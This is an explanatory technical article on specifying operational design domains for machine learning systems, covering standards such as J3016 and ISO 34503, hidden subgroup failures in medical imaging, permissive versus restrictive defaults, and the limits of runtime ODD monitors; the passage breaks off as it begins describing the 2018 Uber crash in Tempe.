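# Specifying operational design domains for machine learning systems: approximation, gaps and contradictions

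## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term is used mainly in automated driving. Software that can drive on a motorway in light rain may fail on a snowy farm track, so a manufacturer specifies the conditions it has designed for and arranges for a person to take over, or for the vehicle to stop automatically, in any others.

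A real example is the operational design domain of Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024), a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center, lists the conditions that applied at the time. The driver could switch the system on only on the Autobahn, in heavy traffic, with at least two lanes, no tunnel, visible lane markings and a speed of no more than 60 km/h. The driver had to take over again in heavy rain, a snowstorm, heavy fog or adverse traffic, or at a construction site.

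Much of the software in automated vehicles is machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on example images instead of writing rules. Each image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values or more, and nobody can list the images that the network handles well, so people describe the domain with a short list of attributes. These are properties of the situation that people can name and limit, such as road type or rainfall rate. Judging how well such a list describes the inputs that a network will meet is harder than the Mercedes list suggests.

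### The J3016 definition

The usual starting point is the definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that also sets out six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation, everywhere). J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that the system needs to be present or absent, but the list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to").

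An ODD therefore belongs to a feature rather than to a whole vehicle. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016, makes explicit that each feature has its own ODD, so one vehicle may have one ODD for a traffic-jam feature and another for a parking feature. An ODD includes only the conditions a feature was designed for, so if nobody designed it for fog, fog is outside its ODD even if the system happens to cope with it.

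Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, finds SAE's definition useful but imprecise. SAE does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", or explain how the ODD relates to the wider world it belongs to.

### Four things under one name

Part of the trouble is that people use "ODD" for four different things.

| Term | What it is | What changes it |
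|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The conditions that the world presents, whether or not the system can handle them | Weather, traffic, new roads |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The part of those conditions for which engineers designed the system | A redesign, such as a new sensor |
| ODD specification | The finite set of statements that describes the ODD | An edit to the document |
| Current operational domain | The conditions around the vehicle at this moment | Driving on |

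The ODD and its specification are the pair that people most often confuse, and the difference matters because the specification can be wrong. If engineers designed a car's system for rain of up to 2 mm per hour and someone types 20 in the specification, the system is still designed only for rain of up to 2 mm per hour.

Official glossaries do not always clarify the term. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, gives "current operational domain" as a synonym for ODD, but if the two were the same, a vehicle could never be outside its ODD.

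The same entry also lists "target operational domain" as a synonym. That term comes from the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), where it means the real conditions of the place in which an operator will deploy the system. A city council that wants a driverless shuttle has a target operational domain before any manufacturer has offered it an ODD. The standard is inconsistent about how the two relate. It first describes the target domain as often the larger set, then describes the ODD as generally the larger set, and finally allows either. Where the target domain is larger, the vehicle will meet conditions outside its ODD and needs a safe way to respond.

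### A small formal model

Shakeri uses an imaginary vehicle to show how these things fit together. Its makers allow it to operate on motorways, "where pedestrians are prohibited", at up to 60 km/h.

The model begins with attributes, each of which has a data type, the set of values it can take. Road type is motorway, regional or rural. Presence of a pedestrian is true or false. Operational speed is a real number. An "interpretation" assigns a value to each attribute at a given time and place. The operational domain (OD) is then the set of all combinations of values, which is the product of the data types:

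OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

With road type and pedestrians alone, the domain has 3 × 2 = 6 members, from (motorway, true) to (rural, false). Adding speed makes the domain infinite, so the specification has to describe it with a finite number of rules instead of listing its members.

Those rules are statements of the form "attribute, relation, value", where the relation is =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. Not every relation suits every attribute ("road type > motorway" has no meaning). The example needs three:

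- S₁: road type = motorway
- S₂: pedestrian present = false
- S₃: speed < 60 km/h

The specification is their conjunction, S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃, which is true only when all three statements are true. The ODD is the set of situations that satisfy it:

ODD = {s ∈ OD : Spec(s) = true}

Of the six combinations of road type and pedestrians, only (motorway, false) passes. An ODD monitor is a function that runs during operation and checks whether the vehicle is inside its ODD by evaluating the same formula on current sensor values. Shakeri uses a permissive default, assuming that the system accepts every value of any attribute the specification does not mention.

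The grammar allows negation and conjunction, from which an author can also build "or" and "if … then". Each statement compares a single attribute with a fixed value, so the grammar cannot express a comparison between attributes, such as "slower than the speed at which the car can stop within the visible distance". It also cannot express a condition on duration, such as ten minutes of rain, and Shakeri leaves time-dependent statements to later work.

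Even in an example this small, the wording and the formulas don't match. A speed of exactly 60 km/h is inside the ODD according to the sentence ("up to") but outside it according to S₃ ("<"). If a motorist gets out of a broken-down car on a road where pedestrians are prohibited, the motorist becomes a pedestrian and S₂ is false, but the sentence still holds because it describes the road's legal status. Shakeri's slides also give the resulting ODD as (motorway, true), which means a motorway with a pedestrian on it. These errors are easy to fix, but a researcher whose subject is precise specification made them in an example of two or three statements, and a real specification has far more.

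The model is also circular because it defines the ODD as whatever satisfies the specification, so no specification can be wrong about its ODD. Shakeri's definition in words instead describes the ODD as the part of the operational domain in which engineers designed the system to operate safely. A specification can be inaccurate only under this second definition.

### What engineers use the specification for

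Engineers first use the ODD specification to choose data. ISO makes analysis of the ODD one of the first steps in verifying an automated driving system, because engineers derive test scenarios from it. They then use the specification to classify each scenario as inside, outside or at the boundary of the ODD, and to measure how much of the ODD the scenarios cover together. ISO also wants tests outside the ODD, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system in situations it wasn't meant for. The same boundaries apply to a machine learning component's training data. If the ODD includes wet motorways at dusk, the training set needs images of them, and a condition missing from the specification may well be missing from both the training set and the test set.

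The specification also limits the manufacturer's safety claim to the conditions inside the ODD. The manufacturer supports that claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Without the limit, it would have to argue that the car is safe anywhere, which no manufacturer could support. In a concept paper for its own ODD format, ASAM, an automotive standards association, treats the ODD definition as part of the vehicle's safety concept, valid for the vehicle's whole life.

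Finally, the specification determines when the system must hand over or stop. ISO/SAE use the word "fallback" for the response when a vehicle leaves its ODD or a relevant part fails. At Level 3, the system asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while it waits. At Level 4, the system must reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own, for instance by switching on the hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. A vehicle can leave its ODD even when conditions improve, as a traffic-jam feature does when the jam clears. The system may also drive outside its ODD for a short time while it carries out the fallback.

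### The main documents

ISO 34503, published in August 2023, contains a taxonomy (a hierarchical list of attributes and their possible values) and a format for writing ODD definitions. The taxonomy has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The standard is mainly for Levels 3 and 4, and it does not cover requirements for monitoring the attributes. Shakeri objects to the common name "ODD taxonomy" because an ODD is a property of one particular system, whereas the list describes conditions that any vehicle might meet. On this view, it is a taxonomy of the operational domain.

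The 2020 edition of PAS 1883, published by the British standards body BSI, was a taxonomy that ISO's committee drew on for ISO 34503. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard, with further examples and a fuller account of the grammar. Because the two editions serve different purposes, citations of PAS 1883 need to include the year.

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025. It specifies a data model and exchange formats, including YAML files and spreadsheets, so that software can read an ODD and convert it between formats. ASAM describes ISO 34503 as structured natural language for human readers and OpenODD as mainly for computers.

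### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The treaty behind the technical regulation requires each country to start its own process for writing it into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Regulation No. 185 is still pending. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

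*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft technical regulation required manufacturers to describe the ODD. The draft did not give them a common vocabulary for doing so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, the responsible UN working group listed "ODD description taxonomy" among the matters that the original versions of both regulations do not address. Two manufacturers can therefore both comply while describing the same conditions in different terms and at different levels of detail.

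DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, summarises a national traffic rule that requires the system to ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they soon won't, so a monitor that checks only present conditions would not be enough. In the United States, NHTSA lists "ODD definition and restrictions" among the requirements that individual states may impose, along with permits and registration.

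### The claim about specifications

All these uses assume that the written specification matches the ODD reasonably well. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) doubt that it can match fully. They study uncertainty estimators, which are components that rate how far to trust a neural network's output, rather than whole cars. They take the ODD of such a component (a component ODD) to be the areas of input space, the set of all inputs it could receive, where it should work reliably. An estimator's ODD is usually wider than that of the network it monitors, because the estimator must keep working when the network receives unfamiliar inputs.

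Sicking and colleagues say that specifying an ODD in a complex, high-dimensional space is "approximate and incomplete by its very nature". They add that specifications may vary in level of detail and sometimes contradict themselves. They make these claims in a single sentence, without arguing for them, before turning to remedies.

ISO supports part of this. It accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment, and it lets different parties write theirs at different levels of detail. The phrase "by its very nature" is a stronger claim, because it implies that more work on the list of attributes will reduce the mismatch between specification and ODD but never remove it.

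## Why named attributes only approximate a region of inputs

A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of 1920 × 1080 × 3 numbers, about 6.2 million, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network receives only these numbers. An ODD specification may limit twenty attributes, and those limits constrain the 6.2 million numbers very little.

### The mapping from inputs to attribute values

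Let X be the input space, which here contains every image the camera could deliver, and let A be the set of all combinations of attribute values. Labelling images with their attribute values is a mapping from X to A:

α : X → A

The specification permits a subset P of these combinations. The region of input space that it describes is the set of images whose labels belong to P:

R = {x ∈ X : α(x) ∈ P}

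Many different images have the same labels. The combination "motorway, daylight, no rain, no pedestrian" in A covers images of every motorway, with every height of the sun and every arrangement of cars and lorries. This set of images is also irregular, because two images with identical labels can differ in nearly every pixel, while adding a distant pedestrian changes a label but only a few dozen pixels.

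The formula is a simplification because a single image doesn't show some attributes, such as air temperature or the car's own speed. Engineers take these from other sensors or from data stored with the image.

Inputs with the same attribute values can differ enough to greatly change a model's error rate. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checks whether six numbers, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation, fall within the ranges of a normal approach. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The researchers then added blur, fog, brightness or noise to the same images. This did not change the six numbers, so the monitor accepted exactly the same images as before,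 but under the strongest noise the network made errors on 81.6% of all 2,212 images.

The written ODD in this experiment requires clear daylight, so a foggy image violates it even though the dataset has no weather records for the monitor to check. The ODD sets no limit on sensor noise or focus, so a noisy image of a clear day satisfies every condition in it.

### An axis that nobody can name

Sicking and colleagues draw the problem as a plane in which each point is an input. The horizontal axis is an interpretable property, such as rainfall rate. The vertical axis, which they call "not specifiable", stands for variation that has no meaning to people. The ODD of a machine learning model is an interval on the horizontal axis, and the ODD of its uncertainty estimator is a wider interval around it. Grey crosses inside the wider interval mark example inputs that belong in the estimator's domain,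 and red crosses outside it mark inputs that don't. The crosses are at random heights.

An interval on the horizontal axis corresponds to a vertical strip of the plane with no top or bottom. Whoever writes the specification can narrow the strip but cannot exclude only a patch halfway up where the model fails. The drawing is a toy example, as Sicking and colleagues say, and an easy case for the specification, because horizontal position alone separates the two kinds of cross.

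The pattern is much less clear in the runway data, where the ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the original test images. The network made errors on about 22% of the rejected images and about 20% of the accepted ones, so the boundary barely separated the images the network handled well from those it didn't. Good performance outside the boundary would do no harm, but a safety case needs good performance inside it.

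Some of the vertical axis can be specified, so "not specifiable" is too strong a description of all of it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by frequency spectrum, which describes how much of an image is broad shading and how much is fine detail. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). AUC varied more between the spectral groups than between random groups of the same size and disease rate, in some cases nearly twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation. The main comparison pooled images from four datasets, so differences between hospitals may explain part of the variation, but performance also varied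 between spectral groups within single datasets.

Software can compute the slope of an X-ray image's spectrum, and an engineer can put a limit on it. But a radiologist would not describe an X-ray that way, so the people who operate the system cannot interpret the limit.

### Failures inside the permitted conditions

A specified region can differ from the intended one because the attributes miss variation that affects the model, their measured values are wrong, or a sharp limit divides a property that varies gradually. Most of the evidence on missed variation comes from medicine, where hospitals record a lot about each patient. Medical researchers seldom use the term ODD, but "frontal chest X-rays of adults" describes a domain in the same way as "motorways in daylight".

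*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem its usual name, hidden stratification. The data contain subgroups nobody has recognised, on which a model may perform much worse than its average suggests. In one example, a network detected pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, so the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists traces of care, such as these drains, and image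 artefacts peculiar to one hospital among the usual causes of hidden failures.

The problem persists in datasets with far better records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used 223,228 chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and the direction of the X-ray beam. They trained a network on 80% of the images to detect an enlarged heart. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and image features from a separate model with no medical training. Accuracy on the test images ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by a recorded attribute, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across the groups the algorithm found.

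The lowest accuracy, 0.61, needs caution because the network's predictions helped define the group. The network predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone in it, and an algorithm that groups images with positive predictions will naturally collect many false alarms. A better example is a pair of groups with similar recorded attributes and many support devices, such as tubes and lines. The network found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in the other. The 39% figure is imprecise, at plus or minus 18 percentage points, but the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

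Because nobody knows the true subgroups in real data, Bissoto and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They added two artefacts to the X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the corner, and made both more common in images of diseased patients. A network trained on these images could use the artefacts as a shortcut. In the test images, the artefacts were equally common among diseased and healthy patients. An analysis given information about only one artefact missed the much larger differences in accuracy caused by the other. The clustering algorithm, which was given no information about either, separated all four combinations of the two artefacts being present or absent.

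Results like these can add attributes to the list. One group on which the network performed poorly in the real data contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the network to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and on healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker images, although only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers. Another group had no strong association with any recorded attribute, so the researchers had nothing to add from it. This is some evidence that the mismatch shrinks with work but does not disappear, though a radiologist might still find what the images in this second group have in common.

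### Wrong labels and sharp limits

Even a well-chosen attribute is only useful if someone can measure it. Image datasets rarely come with labels for the attributes in an ODD, and labelling them by hand is expensive. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label the images. The image classifier they tested correctly recognised the class "person" in 94.4% of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Its error rate for women wearing hats was 38% according to CLIP's labels, but 69% according to the dataset's own attribute labels.

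The gap follows from how a mixed group averages out. Let S mean that the photograph really shows a woman in a hat, C that CLIP labelled it so, and e that the classifier made an error. If p is the share of CLIP's group that really belongs there, then

P(e | C) = p · P(e | C, S) + (1 − p) · P(e | C, not S)

CLIP put 7,393 photographs in this group, but the dataset has only 2,947 women in hats, so p was at most 0.40. At least 60% of the group were other people, who lowered its error rate because the classifier recognised them more often.

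Gannamaneni and colleagues had people check 60 images per attribute to estimate how reliable CLIP's labels were, then used the result to correct the error rates. The estimate for women in hats rose to 61%, much closer to the true rate. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot the true rate of 51%, giving 69%. The correction assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of CLIP's, but the researchers found that this was not always true. For example, a half-hidden pedestrian may be hard both to label and to detect.

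Sharp limits cause trouble even when the measurement is perfect. Dario and colleagues applied each corruption to their runway images at three strengths, with these error rates:

| Corruption | None | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Defocus blur | 20.2% | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Brightness | 20.2% | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |

The fog figures don't show where a limit should go. Blur reduces performance mostly above the small level, but three levels are too few to show whether performance drops suddenly or declines steadily. Wherever the author sets the limit, two nearly identical images can fall on opposite sides of it, so that one counts as inside the domain and the other as outside.

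One alternative is to let a situation belong to the domain by degrees. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe operating conditions by typical examples, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime with an image contrast of 0.67. The degree to which new conditions o belong with an example p depends on the distance between them:

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

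Here σ describes how widely the group spreads. The value is 1 at the example, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at a distance of 2σ. This describes rain or contrast more accurately than a single cut-off. But a car either relies on its camera at a given moment or doesn't, so the monitor built on these values still has to output yes or no.

### From the system's ODD to the component's

Engineers usually begin with the ODD of the whole system and derive the component ODD from it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for aviation, where engineers have long passed requirements down from the aircraft to its parts. They start with the aircraft's domain and derive from it the domain of a subsystem, then of an "ML constituent" (the model together with the software that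 prepares its inputs and processes its outputs), and finally of the model itself. A part's domain may be smaller than the system's, the same, or larger to leave a margin.

The paper's example starts from a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. Speed is given as a Mach number, its ratio to the local speed of sound. A constituent used during take-off covers the part of the envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, minus a corner that no take-off can reach because no airport has a runway at 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, this step has excluded them by mistake, and the engineers may find out only in service. The engineers then raise the model's lower altitude limit to sea level because they have too little data from airports below it. This exclusion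 is deliberate, and the rest of the constituent can keep such inputs away from the model.

The most serious omission from the example's parameters is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model can therefore receive a normal-looking pair of values and give a response that is right for other conditions. Kaakai and colleagues use "Novelty" for data that are inside the ODD only because the specification lacks a parameter that would have excluded them. This specification has only two parameters, both plain numbers, so the problem here does not come from the size of images.

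Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect Novelty data during operation, because if engineers could detect them, they would already have made the relevant property a parameter. But engineers can overlook a property they are able to measure. Airliners routinely measure outside temperature, so omitting it from the parameters in this example would be an oversight that a better list could fix.

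For cameras, engineers must also translate the conditions into image properties. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) did this in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* for a system that uses a radar and a camera to watch for intruding drones. The table lists some of their system-level conditions beside the closest image-level ones.

| Condition for the system | Condition for the image | What is lost |
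|---|---|---|
| Drone 0.5 to 1 m in size, up to 800 m away | Size of the object in pixels | Real size and distance: 0.5 m at 400 m looks the same as 1 m at 800 m |
| Sunny to slightly cloudy | Average brightness within a set range | Where the light is: an evenly grey image can have the same average as one that is half glare, half shadow |
| Urban, suburban or rural area | Main frequencies in the image | What the background is: different surfaces can have equally fine texture |
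| Drone arrives from any side | Positions spread evenly over the image | How often drones really appear in each place |

The translation also helps because software can check image-level conditions on every image in a dataset. When Belcaid and colleagues checked theirs, they found 70% of the drones in a narrow area at the centre of the image. A network trained on those images might have learned to look only there. The team cropped the originals differently to make new images, so that the drones were spread evenly across the frame. This even spread is itself an assumption, since the radar would normally point the camera at the drone, but they chose it to avoid depending on the radar.

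Image-level conditions are also easy to get wrong. Belcaid and colleagues require 95% of objects to measure between 20 and 100 px², but when they check the dataset, they count boxes of up to 100 by 100 pixels, which is 10,000 px². They presumably mean the length of a side, so someone who took the unit literally would build a very different dataset.

Some conditions translate into image properties much better than others. The landing approach that Dario and colleagues monitored comes from *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which gives it as ranges for the six numbers, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the touchdown target. Engineers can use standard geometry to calculate where the runway's corners appear in the image from these numbers and the camera's focal length. There is no such formula for weather. Cappi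 and colleagues suggest translating it into contrast and brightness, and ask engineers to justify the choice.

In their work, a limit at the component level also changed the system's ODD. Google Earth Studio, which they used to generate training images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they narrowed the ODD to clear daylight. They later added a flight simulator that could produce other weather and lighting, which made the restriction unnecessary. The data did not fully match even the conditions that had exact numbers. When Dario and colleagues checked the resulting dataset's 12,212 training images, only 64% were within the six ranges.

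### When an approximate description is enough

This may not matter much if performance varies smoothly, and engineers have long relied on smoothness. Sicking and colleagues point out that a machine part has few inputs, such as the forces on it, so engineers can test it at selected points and treat most other conditions as lying between them. Physical laws keep the part's behaviour stable between the tested points.

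Suppose the error rate changes by at most L for each unit of a single attribute, and engineers test at values h apart. Any value between two tested ones is at most h/2 from the nearer one, so their error rates differ by at most L · h/2. For example, if a car's error rate rises by at most 2 percentage points for each extra millimetre of rain per hour, and engineers test at every whole millimetre, the rate in between is at most 1 percentage point worse than at the nearest tested value. An error of a few tenths of a millimetre per hour in the specified limit would hardly matter.

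The error rate in this argument is an average over all the images that share an attribute value. Such averages may well be smooth, as the fog figures suggest, but they do not guarantee performance on any particular image. Sicking and colleagues note that machine learning models learn from extremely sparse samples of a huge input space, so one can hardly tell whether a new image lies between the training examples or beyond them. Certain tiny changes to an image can also alter a model's output completely.

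A manufacturer that needs only the average error rate does not have to name every attribute. If it tests on a random sample of the images that the system will receive in operation, each hidden subgroup appears in the sample about as often as in real use. The measured error rate is therefore right on average, even if nobody knows that the subgroups exist.

That works only while the mix of cases stays the same. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures. If half the fractures at another hospital were subtle, the same network would miss about 5.7% of all fractures instead of 1.9%. An ODD specified as "pelvic X-rays" covers both hospitals, and a check that the data are representative would not reveal the difference if it used the definition that Cappi and colleagues quote,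 which compares distributions only for the parameters that define the ODD.

The average is also the wrong measure when some errors are much worse than others. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one already treated with a drain is usually harmless. A hospital that relied on the overall AUC of 0.87 would overestimate the network's performance on the patients who most need a diagnosis.

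## What a specification leaves out

Specifications omit hidden subgroups of X-rays because nobody has noticed them. They also omit conditions that anyone could name, such as a funeral procession or a load of timber lying across the road. Authors leave these out because the list of such conditions has no natural end, so everyone who uses the specification has to decide whether an unmentioned condition is inside the ODD.

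### A list that nobody can finish

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list the factors they found relevant when validating self-driving cars. They argue that a geofence, a boundary on a map within which the car may drive, is far from enough to make validation manageable. A geofence limits which roads the car uses but not what happens on them.

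The conditions on Koopman and Fratrik's list include temporary traffic rules, such as those for a hurricane evacuation. The objects include street festivals, draft animals, endangered species and low-flying aircraft. The events include civilians directing traffic, people using chairs to reserve parking spaces, and attacks on the vehicle. Koopman and Fratrik also want the specification to record which conditions are rare but still in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Otherwise, an engineer who finds no toll booth in a month of recordings might conclude that the car will never have to handle one.

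Koopman and Fratrik think any such list is unlikely to be complete. An excerpt on Koopman's blog ends with a question about whether they had missed any aspect of the ODD, and a reader suggested adding opportunities for malicious exploitation. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* mentions a proposal to use the list as the starting point for a public master list. Each manufacturer would then not have to think of items such as funeral processions independently, although the master list would also have gaps.

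One reason a specification leaves things out is that new things keep appearing. Koopman and Fratrik included delivery robots in their list, which an author twenty years earlier would have had no reason to mention. Another reason is that no test can show that a list is complete, because people can check it only against things they have already met or imagined.

### Complete relative to a taxonomy

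ASAM's OpenODD concept paper measures completeness against a reference, the taxonomy from which the specification's author takes the attributes. (ASAM usually calls this an ontology, which is a taxonomy together with relations and constraints between attributes.) The taxonomy can never be exhaustive, but a specification is complete relative to it if it settles, for every attribute in the taxonomy, what is inside the ODD and what is outside.

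Suppose a taxonomy lists four kinds of rainfall: low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. A specification that permits low and medium rainfall and excludes the other two is complete relative to this taxonomy, even though it doesn't cover hail.

Real taxonomies are too long for authors to decide on every item separately, so they choose a default. A permissive default puts whatever the specification does not mention inside the ODD, and a restrictive default puts it outside. ASAM illustrates the difference with a specification that contains no statements. Its example taxonomy includes urban roads, three ranges of lane width, three levels of traffic density, and sunny, foggy, rainy and snowy weather. The blank specification allows all of these under a permissive default and none of them under a restrictive one, in which case the vehicle may not drive anywhere.

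In symbols, let T be the set of items in the taxonomy, A the items that the specification explicitly allows, and B the items that it explicitly bans. The items inside the ODD are then:

- restrictive default: A
- permissive default: T \ B (everything in T except B)

A blank specification has A = B = ∅, so the restrictive default gives the empty set and the permissive default gives the whole of T. Both blank specifications are complete relative to the taxonomy, because each gives an answer for every item in it. An author can therefore achieve relative completeness without knowing anything about the vehicle, since ASAM requires only a reference to a taxonomy and a choice of default.

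ASAM warns against leaving out attributes with numerical values. A permissive specification that does not mention lane width permits every width in the taxonomy, including lanes narrower than 2 metres. ASAM doubts that a vehicle of ordinary size could handle a lane 1.5 metres wide, and recommends stating numerical limits whichever default the specification uses.

### The case for a restrictive default

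The main argument for the restrictive default comes from MUSICC, a British project that built a catalogue of test scenarios for automated vehicles. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), written for the project, notes that the world contains conditions no taxonomy includes. A restrictive default clearly puts these conditions outside the ODD, whereas a permissive default leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may operate in them. The restrictive result agrees with J3016, since engineers are unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system to function in conditions they did not foresee.

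ASAM quotes this argument and recommends a restrictive default for the specification as a whole, although individual statements may include or exclude things. The two organisations differ slightly on what a permissive default means for items missing from the taxonomy.

| Item | Restrictive default | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy, but not mentioned in the specification | Outside | Inside |
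| Not in the taxonomy | Outside | Undefined (Connected Places Catapult); outside until someone adds it to the taxonomy, then inside (ASAM) |

In ASAM's version, if someone adds "cloudburst" to the rainfall taxonomy, every existing specification with a permissive default then allows cloudbursts, even though nobody has redesigned a vehicle or edited a specification. An author who wants to ban cloudbursts can't do so until the taxonomy contains the word.

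The restrictive default can also cause errors when the taxonomy is updated. Connected Places Catapult points out that this default excludes any newly added item, which is a mistake if the vehicle will meet that item. Engineers who use the specification to select test scenarios will then leave out every scenario that contains it. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither default prevents such errors, and recommends tying each specification to a single version of the taxonomy.

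Still, a good reason to prefer the restrictive default is that it makes omissions easier to notice. If an author forgets to list something the vehicle needs, such as roundabouts, the vehicle refuses to enter them and somebody soon complains. If an author using a permissive default forgets to ban something dangerous, the vehicle keeps driving, and an accident may be the first sign of the mistake. The restrictive default has this advantage only if the vehicle can recognise the forgotten item.

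The names of the two defaults are also easy to confuse. Connected Places Catapult defines a restrictive specification as one that lists what is allowed, but a few lines later gives "not dirt roads" as an example of restrictive language. ASAM warns that a sentence that allows something sounds permissive in everyday usage, even though a specification made up of such sentences is restrictive.

### What a monitor cannot exclude

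A restrictive default is a rule for reading the specification. To apply it on the road, an ODD monitor has to detect that something unlisted is present, which it usually cannot do.

Let s be the set of everything relevant in the present situation. The restrictive rule says that the vehicle is inside its ODD only if every member of s is on the allowed list:

s ⊆ A

The monitor, however, can recognise only items in the taxonomy, so at best it checks

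(s ∩ T) ⊆ A

Suppose the allowed list is {motorway, light rain} and a light aircraft is making an emergency landing on the motorway. The situation s is {motorway, aircraft}, so the rule puts it outside the ODD. But if the taxonomy has no entry for aircraft, the monitor detects only {motorway}, which is on the list, and lets the car drive on. Kaakai and colleagues' term "Novelty" fits this case too.

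The same gap appears in the procedure that Connected Places Catapult suggests for searching a scenario database. In its example, the taxonomy has items A to Z, and a restrictive specification allows C to Y. The procedure first finds the items the specification leaves out, which are A, B and Z, then searches for scenarios that satisfy NOT (A OR B OR Z). A permissive specification that bans A, B and Z produces the same search. Neither specification excludes a scenario for containing something outside the taxonomy, so the choice of default makes no difference for such things.

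Some attributes are easier to protect against omissions because they have a value in every situation. There is always some kind of road surface, for instance, so a monitor can treat a situation as outside the domain unless it recognises a permitted surface. Connected Places Catapult suggests including an "other" item at each level of the taxonomy for this purpose, so that an author could exclude "other junction types" without naming them.

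The monitor still has to classify the unfamiliar thing as "other" rather than as something it knows. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, show a picture in which an object detector has labelled street art on a building as a bus. Any list of objects expected in city driving would include "bus", so a monitor relying on that detector would not flag the error.

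The restrictive rule, read strictly, would also exclude too much. Every real street contains something no author has listed, such as a burst balloon or an unusual statue, so no vehicle would ever be inside its ODD. Authors avoid this by limiting the rule to things that matter for driving, but somebody has to judge in advance what matters. Connected Places Catapult accepts that some risk will remain, because the monitor has its own design specification and can miss events outside it. It gives the example of an asteroid landing on a highway, which no reasonable regulator would require every car to detect.

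### The Uber crash in Tempe

In practice, conditions that people can name cause trouble more often than rare events such as asteroid strikes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes Uber's limits on testing and how the software responded.

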